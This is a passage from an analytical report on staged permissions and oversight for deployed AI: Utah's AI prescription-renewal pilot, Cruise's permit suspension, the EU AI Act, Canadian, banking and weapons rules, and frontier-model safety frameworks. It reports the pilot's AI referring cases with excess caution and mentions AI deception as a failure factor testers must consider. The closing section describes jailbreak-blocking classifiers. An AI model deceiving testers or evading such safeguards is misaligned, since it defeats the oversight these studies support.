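Two systems that each disagree with physicians in four of 250 cases would both score 98.4% and pass, however serious the disagreements were. In all four of the first system's cases, the physicians might have wanted a recent blood test that would have come back normal. The second system might have renewed a blood thinner for a patient with signs of internal bleeding and had three other, trivial disagreements.

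Agreement can also be high when the AI and its reviewers are both wrong. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of bleeding, the AI and the physician would both approve the blood thinner, and the case would count as a success. According to meeting minutes published by the State of Utah, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as its information, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose.

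The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May addressed both problems. On missing information, the office considered refusing renewals unless Doctronic could see the patient's medical record or a clinician had spoken to the patient by video. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and note why they decline. A strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help (by one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider), and the memorandum notes that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs without a full record.

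The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since past records matter most in long-term illness and a pharmacist may know the patient. But it justifies the softer rule partly by the fact that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, and that reason no longer applies once phase one ends. The office should therefore decide the question again before phase two.

On severity, the proposals were more specific:

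- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of that type.
- Before each renewal, patients on three drugs that prevent clots would answer questions about signs of bleeding, including bleeding in the brain, about newly started drugs that interact, such as aspirin, and about recent or planned invasive procedures. Any worrying answer would send them to a physician.
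- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal.

These changes narrow the permission only for the most dangerous drugs, which is what a rule for reducing permissions should do. According to slides from the State of Utah, one drug has come off the list, and outsiders are to validate the data that Doctronic reports. But the changes followed public criticism by members of the medical and pharmacy boards rather than a trigger in the contract, so a dangerous drug that no one had criticized could have stayed on the list.

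A better rule would score every disagreement for severity and treat severe ones separately. After one wrongly renewed clot-preventing drug, the whole class could again need approval before renewal, whatever the overall percentage. The company could also test directly for a known danger, as with torn aortas. If the system correctly referred all 29 simulated patients who described bleeding, that would rule out a miss rate of one in ten.

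### Widening the scope restarts the count

In 31% of the cases that the AI referred to a physician, or nearly 9% of all requests, the physician thought it had been too cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state's office, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, called overcaution welcome in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

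The office is right to wait. If Doctronic moved those requests into the approved group, the share it approves would rise from 72% to about 81%, and the added cases would be ones the AI had classed as doubtful. The 91% agreement doesn't measure how the tuned system would do on these cases, because it comes from a more cautious version. The tuned system's decisions should again need approval before they take effect, at least for requests that the old version would have referred.

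The same applies to new drugs. Pavelle hopes to add diabetes drugs and injections once the company has shown that the system is safe and effective. A good record with blood-pressure pills is some evidence that the system identifies patients correctly and asks its questions, but hardly any evidence that it notices the particular dangers of insulin.

### California's driverless permits and Cruise

California uses staged permissions for driverless cars. A company needs three permits in turn from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV): to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the cars for public use. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Each DMV permit covers stated roads and conditions, and companies must report collisions.

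Revised rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 require a company to drive 50,000 test miles with ordinary cars, or 500,000 with heavy lorries, at one stage before applying for the next. As a test of safety, 50,000 miles is very little compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, so it is better understood as a minimum for applying. The revision also lets the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

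Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, has been the hardest test of the system so far. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, a second regulator, the DMV, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

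On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for public use and for driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

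Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it to officials, but that a bad internet connection may have interfered. The firm also concluded that staff had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

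The suspension worked in that it took the cars off the road and moved Cruise down to a stage at which a human could intervene. But the cars ran for three weeks after the crash, partly because the DMV lacked the most important fact about it. In the first days, the DMV's ability to stop the cars depended on the company's account of its own failure, and a company has the strongest reason to be vague about a failure when the regulator most needs detail.

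Utah has the same weakness, because Doctronic's physicians review its AI and Doctronic writes the monthly reports. The contract requires it to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so if a patient falls ill and goes to a hospital that never contacts the company, Doctronic need not report it. The state has begun an independent review. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows for outside auditors from the start, which suggests that the state learned from the first pilot. A regulator could go further and have hospitals or pharmacies send it reports directly.

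### Monitoring that can lead to withdrawal

A deployer can withdraw a permission in time only if it notices that something has gone wrong. In medicine, there often seems to be no plan for this. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market and found that only 62 (9%) mentioned a prospective study to monitor the device after release. Manufacturers may have had plans that they left out of the summaries, and they must report serious harm in any case, but such reports depend on somebody connecting the harm to the device.

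Newer figures suggest that the first months after authorisation matter most. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, objects that many organisations produce dashboards and audits without deciding how to respond to a bad result. The deployer should choose a response for each measure before the system starts, while nobody yet has an interest in explaining away poor results.

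For a prescription system, useful measures include:

- how often physicians, pharmacists and patients override the system or ask for a human;
- the share of requests that it approves, since a sudden rise may mean that an update has made it less careful;
- the mix of patients and drugs, to detect distribution shift;
- what happened to patients afterwards, from follow-up calls or hospital records;
- whether the reports arrive on time.

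Doctronic's contract covers the first two well and the fourth poorly. It also includes customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, which are useful but would not reveal a dangerous renewal.

To set a trigger, the deployer has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose a company accepts an error rate of 1% and physicians review 400 random renewals a month. At that rate, they should find about four errors a month. If the rule is to suspend the system at nine or more, chance alone will lead to a suspension in about 2% of months, or about once in four years. If the true rate rises to 3%, the system will be suspended within the first month about 85% of the time.

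With only 100 reviews a month, a trigger of four errors gives about the same number of false alarms but has only about a 35% chance of catching the rise in any given month. A deployer who wants quick detection needs more reviews, and should know this before agreeing to check a sample of unspecified size.

Rare errors need a different approach, because small samples hardly ever include them. Suppose Doctronic reached phase three and renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, and one in 500 contained a particular serious error. Reviewing 5% of them would uncover the first such error after five or six months on average, after the error had affected about 22 patients. Reviewing 10% would cut this to about three months and 12 patients. It would be more efficient to keep reviewing every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and only a small sample of the rest. For the worst harms, a single case should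 automatically pause Doctronic's renewals of that drug until someone has found the cause.

Withdrawal also has to be practical. A clinic that has let go the staff who renewed prescriptions cannot easily switch the AI off, because patients would run out of their drugs. It needs either staff who can take over or an earlier version of the system that it still trusts. Partial steps help, as they did in California, because a regulator that can only choose between full permission and none will probably wait too long to act.

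### Who bears the risk of learning

One objection to staged permissions is that the first patients or road users serve as test subjects. The later, larger group gets a system whose faults the first group discovered, sometimes by being harmed.

Staging reduces the total harm. If a system made a serious error once in 250 renewals, giving it to 50,000 patients at once would lead to about 200 such errors. In a staged trial, about one would occur in the first 250 cases, where a physician might stop the error. About four more would occur in the next 1,000, after which the state could end the trial. But the alternative may be not to use the system at all, which would spare the early patients this risk.

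Defenders reply that existing practice harms people too. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If AI renewals prevented even a small share of these deaths, delaying them would lead to deaths that could have been avoided. But the state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot makes patients more likely to take their drugs. Until it does, the hoped-for benefit can't justify much risk.

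Consent makes some difference. Doctronic's patients are told that they are dealing with an AI and can ask for a physician at any point. People who have no regular doctor or live far from one have the most to gain, but they also have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is less free than that of someone who could call a clinic. They may also differ from later users, in which case their experience is a poor guide to what will happen when others join.

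The deployer can make the bargain fairer. It can learn as much as possible from simulated patients and old records before anyone relies on the system. It can keep phase one long for dangerous drugs, since patients face little added risk while an attentive physician approves every renewal. It can also accept liability, because early patients who are injured should not also have to bear the cost of their injuries. Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and Nolla's contract forbids such disclaimers.

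Driverless cars are the harder case, because most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. No notice or consent form could have reached the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged, and she could have opted out only by staying off the streets. The fairest condition is probably that before each expansion a company shows, with a safety driver or on closed roads where necessary, that its cars are unlikely to add to the danger such people already face from human drivers. Fifty thousand miles is too little driving to show that for serious injuries, so early fleets should stay small and slow, and victims should not have to prove which line of software was at fault to be compensated.

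## What laws and supervisors require a deployer to know

Utah and California decide whether a particular company's product may run, but most deployers work under general rules. The European Union's AI Act covers a wide range of civilian uses. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decisions by federal departments, and guidance from three American regulators covers models in large banks. Weapons come under the law of armed conflict, which some countries supplement with their own policies, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

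None of these rules requires a full explanation of how a system works before it can be used. They differ in who must know about the system's errors, how much more they require when errors are more serious, and what happens when that knowledge is missing.

| | Who should know what | How demands rise with severity | If the knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must find foreseeable risks; the deployer must appoint overseers who understand the system's limits | One large step, from ordinary to high-risk uses | Fines; a deployer with reason to suspect danger must suspend use |
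| Canadian directive | The department assesses the impact and trains its staff | Four levels | Senior officials can refuse approval at the top two levels |
| US bank guidance | The bank should understand the model's limitations | Gradually, with the model's importance to the bank | Limits or closer monitoring; no penalty for ignoring the guidance |
| Law of armed conflict and Directive 3000.09 | The state reviews the weapon; the commander foresees its effects in a given attack | Lighter review for some purely defensive weapons | The weapon or the attack may be unlawful |

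### The European Union's high-risk class

The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it at work. How much each must do depends on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The next class, high-risk, covers uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and robot-assisted surgery. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act does not regulate most other systems.

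The Act attaches the same duties to a readable model and an opaque one if they do the same job. It has no rule against black boxes in the high-risk class, though Corrêa and Mönig advised against them. Emergency triage and credit scoring are high-risk because they appear in Annex III, a list of uses. An AI component can also be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

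The provider has to know the most. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. This process is similar to an FMEA without a prescribed scoring scale.

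Article 13 passes part of this knowledge to the deployer through the instructions for use. For a triage tool, they would have to cover:

- the tool's purpose and the accuracy a hospital can expect, including how the provider measured it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, such as missing vital signs;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as using an adult tool on children;
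- where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups of patients;
- where applicable, any features that help to explain its outputs;
- how people should oversee it.

A hospital with good instructions would know many of the tool's likely errors and something about their severity. But the provider can pass on only what it knows or could have foreseen. If the developers of the pneumonia network had not noticed the asthma pattern, their instructions would have omitted it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so the hospital has to judge whether the stated accuracy is good enough.

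Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice when they behave oddly, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

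If a deployer has reason to think a system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Wood and Rebera would have the deployer understand the system before using it, whereas this duty begins only once the deployer has grounds for suspicion. A hospital that hardly monitors its tool is less likely to find such grounds, so the effectiveness of this duty depends mostly on the duty to monitor.

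Article 27 also requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must take the provider's instructions into account when listing the harms, so an omission in the instructions can easily carry over into the assessment.

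The Act imposes many more duties for high-risk systems than for others, but it makes few distinctions within the high-risk class. Largely the same duties apply to a tool that sorts job applications as to one that ranks emergency patients, although Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk. A deployer therefore still needs its own scale of severity.

### Later dates and older systems

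The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| The ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
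| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as triage and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

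High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore install a triage tool in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting them. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool safer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

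The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" as far as they could, but now they only have to take measures that support it. The amendments gave a clearer right to information to those who turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. For example, a hospital that turns an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it the technical access it needs for testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will probably do so.

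### Canada's four levels

The Canadian directive, in effect since 2019, applies when a federal department uses software to make an administrative decision about someone or to help an official make it. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The level depends on how much the decision affects people's rights, health or economic interests, or the environment, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible.

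| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Explanation | General account of common results | On request after a refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
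| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

This is the only one of the four sets of rules in which the requirements for training, outside review and approval all rise in stated steps. It also comes closest to specifying how much more a deployer should understand when errors would be worse, a question Wood and Rebera leave open. But compliance depends on the number of courses and reviewers, and staff aren't tested on what they have learned.

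The questionnaire converts the department's own answers into a percentage that determines the level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III and anything higher level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system that scores 80% for impact can drop from level IV to level III and no longer need the Treasury Board's approval. This rule gives credit for promised precautions before anyone has shown that they work.

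At levels III and IV, the directive also relies on a human decision-maker. The trials with physicians and programmers suggest that this person will miss many errors if the system's recommendation looks plausible. The required explanation has a similar weakness, because an official can give sensible reasons for a refusal that differ from those behind the system's recommendation.

If a department uses proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases. The government may also authorise outsiders to examine it. The department must receive and keep every released version, so an investigator can test the version used for a disputed decision even if the supplier has since replaced it.

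### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

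The guidance accounts for severity by assessing a model's materiality, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement or control financial risk generally counts as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only have to identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models require stricter oversight.

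Materiality mostly measures harm to the bank. A model for a small loan product may count as immaterial even if it wrongly turns down people who have nowhere else to borrow. A bank that wants to rate severity fairly has to also count applicants' losses.

Before using a model, a bank would normally validate it by examining whether the design makes sense, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and planning how to monitor performance. If examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance suggests comparing it with other models or using interpretability measures, such as an estimate of how much an applicant's income contributed to a score. The guidance treats inspection as one source of evidence among several, much as Konrad and colleagues do.

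The reviewers should be independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Banks should also assess risk across all their models, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail together.

A bank may sometimes use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need. It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Wood and Rebera's middle grade of permission has the same structure but a much stricter test. It allows a deployer to use a poorly understood system only when every other option is worse, while a bank could count launching a loan product before a competitor as an urgent need.

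When a supplier withholds its code, data or method, the bank should still validate the model, or have an outsider do so, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. It should also learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, but the guidance gives it no right to this information. A very large bank can make disclosure a condition of buying, while a small one has less bargaining power.

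The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to decide how to control them. In April the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, banks have detailed advice on a simple mortgage-scoring model but not on an agent that refunds customers, which is harder to understand.

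The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is stricter, requiring American lenders to be able to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. A lender that cannot work out why its model rejected someone cannot honestly do this, however low the model's error rate. The lender needs a trustworthy account of individual decisions, but doesn't have to understand the whole model. Rudin warned that explanations that approximate a black box after the fact may not provide such an account.

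### Weapons and the need to foresee their effects

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, but the law of armed conflict does. That law has no explicit rule against opacity, though Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that several existing rules restrict it indirectly. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot make that comparison.

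Kwik and Van Engers expect a commander to have a reasonable understanding of how a weapon will behave in the situation at hand, for example if a crowd gathers or the enemy tries to deceive its sensors, but not to analyse its algorithm when lives are at stake. Developers and reviewers have to find out how the weapon behaves earlier and pass this on. They cite an American Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. Investigators blamed the accident partly on poor attention to finding weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about them.

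Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon, meaning one that nobody can interpret at all, could violate international law. But they accept that knowing how inputs affect the weapon's behaviour would probably be enough for a commander, and good tests can supply much of that knowledge. So for the decision to attack, their standard is closer to requiring performance evidence than their conclusion suggests.

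The case for interpretability is stronger after an attack. A state must investigate violations and try to prevent them from happening again, which is difficult if nobody can determine why a weapon hit a clinic. It must also prosecute the gravest violations. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused intended the result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The user of an opaque weapon can say that the result was unforeseeable, which could protect people who avoided learning about the weapon. States could reduce this problem by making it an offence in itself to fail to test a weapon or to read the test results.

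The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that goes further. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposed ban resembles Wood and Rebera's rule for a deployer without minimal understanding, and has no exception for emergencies. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and would limit their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use.

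The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 sets no such ban. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and controls they can readily understand.

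Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. This review exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack and do not select people as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Although deaths may result, urgency can justify using a weapon before the usual checks are complete, as it can for systems covered by the bank guidance.

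### How predictable is predictable enough?

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), tries to clarify what such rules should require. It distinguishes between predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of why it does what it does. A system can be predictable without being understandable, just as a handler can predict what a dog will do without knowing its reasons.

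The UNIDIR study covers how predictable and understandable a weapon needs to be in a particular use, but it doesn't give commanders a threshold. According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short outside summary, the study recommends standard measures for grading systems, research on the factors that determine how much of each quality a weapon needs, and checking whether training can prepare people for unpredictable behaviour.

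States have discussed these weapons in a UN group of experts that has met formally since 2017. UNIDIR's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022) reports that the meaning of human control has been among the group's most disputed subjects. But three forms of control are now widely accepted as practical limits: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment where it is used, and human interaction with it during use. The first two resemble the limits that a deployer can set from outside without understanding the software.

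In 2023 the states in the talks gave the group a mandate to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. No binding international rule specifically governs autonomous weapons, so the general law and each state's own policy still determine what a commander must know.

### Relying on somebody else's review

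William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. The level they require would depend on what a system does, the likely consequences of failure, and other factors. On a scale from zero to ten, a system that decided whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and most systems involved in using force would need a high score.

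This is a sensible way to tie required knowledge to severity, but there is no agreed way to measure the score. Requiring a score of ten would also rule out any system judged safe on the basis of test results, because testing always leaves some chance of failure. That seems right for decisions about nuclear weapons.

Boothby is also wary of relying on tests alone, since a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons and later make a disastrous mistake. He wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself. No tester can know that such a list is complete for a large opaque model, though the number of failure types seen only once in testing gives a rough idea of how much is missing.

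The state must make this assessment. Boothby argues that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons issued to them comply with the law, as long as they respect any limits in the review or the instructions for use. The state's reviewers would then make much of the technical judgment that Wood and Rebera demand of the commander. This is realistic, because an officer in the field cannot repeat a national testing programme.

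A review, however, covers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If reviewers approved a system for attacking warships on the open sea, a commander could not rely on their approval to use it in a crowded port. Even in the intended setting, the commander has to judge whether a particular attack would do too much harm to civilians. The commander knows the place but depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the weapon, so the instructions that pass between them have to be specific. Kwik and Van Engers recommend approving some weapons only with conditions that state plainly where and when their use is prohibited.

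Civilian deployers also rely on other people's reviews, some of which are less independent than they look. For most uses in Annex III, the AI Act allows the provider to assess its own system, so a European hospital that accepts such an assessment is relying on the seller. A triage tool that is also a medical device may need outside assessment under the rules for devices. Barrett and colleagues' idea of warranted deference is a better standard for the hospital to follow. The hospital should find out who did the review, which version they tested and on what sort of patients, and then test whatever the review left out.

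### Who has the knowledge and who has the duty

All four sets of rules share a weakness, which is that the deployer has to answer for how it uses the system, but the developer usually knows most about the system's training, tests and past failures. The AI Act makes the provider disclose certain facts. Canada tells its departments to secure access by contract, and a defence ministry can demand test results before it buys. American banks have only advice and whatever bargaining power their size gives them. A small clinic not covered by the AI Act may have no legal right to the facts and too little bargaining power to insist on them.

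A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows what can happen when people outside a company cannot get such facts. UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital, such as in a nursing home. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when its subsidiary Optum bought the developer, naviHealth. Patients' families say UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a care-support tool and denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

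Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), describes the case. The evidence for its main claims varies.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth's rate of refusing such care more than doubled after it introduced the system | Finding of a US Senate investigation |
| Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predictions | Investigation by the health news site STAT |
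| When patients appealed, about nine in ten refusals were reversed | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| Fewer than one patient in 500 appealed | Allegation in the lawsuit |

In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. The order did not decide whether the company had done anything wrong.

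The Senate's finding is serious, but it does not prove that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong. Other changes at the company may have contributed to the increase. If STAT's report is right, human review would have offered little protection, because staff who often departed from the predictions would have missed their target.

The alleged appeal figures also don't establish the share of refusals that were wrong, which could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. Of 10,000 refusals, at most about 20 would have led to appeals and 18 to reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate doesn't apply to everyone else. UnitedHealth could have estimated the share to within about five percentage points by having independent doctors review 400 refusals chosen at random, even if nobody involved understood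 the algorithm.

UnitedHealth owned the developer, so the case is not a pure example of a deployer denied information. Patients, their doctors and the public lacked the information. A buyer of the same tool could have lacked it too, and the remedy would have been similar. Cofone argues that the most useful facts here did not depend on the code. The company could have disclosed how often it refused care, for which groups, and how often appeals succeeded, without revealing how the model worked.

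Suppliers often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone accepts that such claims are sometimes true but wants the supplier to justify them for each piece of information. Publishing a fraud detector's exact rules might help fraudsters, but its error rate would hardly help them. Knowing how a system works can also lead to real improvement, as when a borrower raises a credit score by paying bills on time and becomes a better risk. For more sensitive material, an independent auditor can examine the system under a confidentiality agreement and report the results.

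A hospital is in the best position to obtain all this before it signs a contract. It can require error rates for patients like its own, permission to run its own tests, notice of every update, and prompt reports of serious failures at other sites. A supplier may honestly say that the model is too complex to explain why it gave a certain patient a certain rank, but that complexity doesn't prevent the supplier from reporting how many emergencies the model missed in testing. If the supplier refuses both the figures and permission to test, the hospital cannot know how often the tool fails or whom it would harm, and should not use it to rank patients.

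## General-purpose models whose errors cannot be listed in advance

Because a hospital knows what its triage tool is for, it can ask how many emergencies the tool missed. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6, have no fixed job. One customer may use a model to rewrite a bank's software while another asks it about a rash. A hospital that builds a triage tool on such a model can still list the ways triage goes wrong. The model's developer cannot make such a list because it offers the model for almost any purpose.

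The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, replaced it with version 5.1 on 1 September, and replaced that with version 5.2 on 9 November.

The worst errors could be far more severe than a missed emergency. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a system causes one during deployment. By the rule of three divided by the error rate, showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 similar deployments without a catastrophe, or almost 600 years at ten weeks each.

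Finally, the company that trained the model often also decides whether to release it, earns money from the release, and uses the model for its own work. Nobody inside the company can overrule its leadership.

### From listing errors to naming dangers

Developers therefore start from a few outcomes they want to prevent, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help. In a published policy called a safety framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities, describes how it will test for them, and ties safeguards to the results. The company has to judge whether the model could do certain things at all, which doesn't require predicting every mistake the model could make.

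In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and matched them to safety levels. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to move to a higher level, with stricter protections, if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

When Anthropic first applied this rule, such frameworks were voluntary and the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in May 2025. That has changed somewhat, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 refers to a separate compliance framework covering a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

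### May 2025: safeguards without proof of need

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, which it had not used before. Anthropic had not established that the model needed that level. Tests had shown that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it, but Anthropic had warned then that its next models might. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at the second level.

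The first of the safeguards' two aims was to stop people from using the model for work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate AI classifiers checked users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, attacks that repeatedly get past the safeguards and so let someone extract a long series of instructions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to retrain the classifiers on similar ones.

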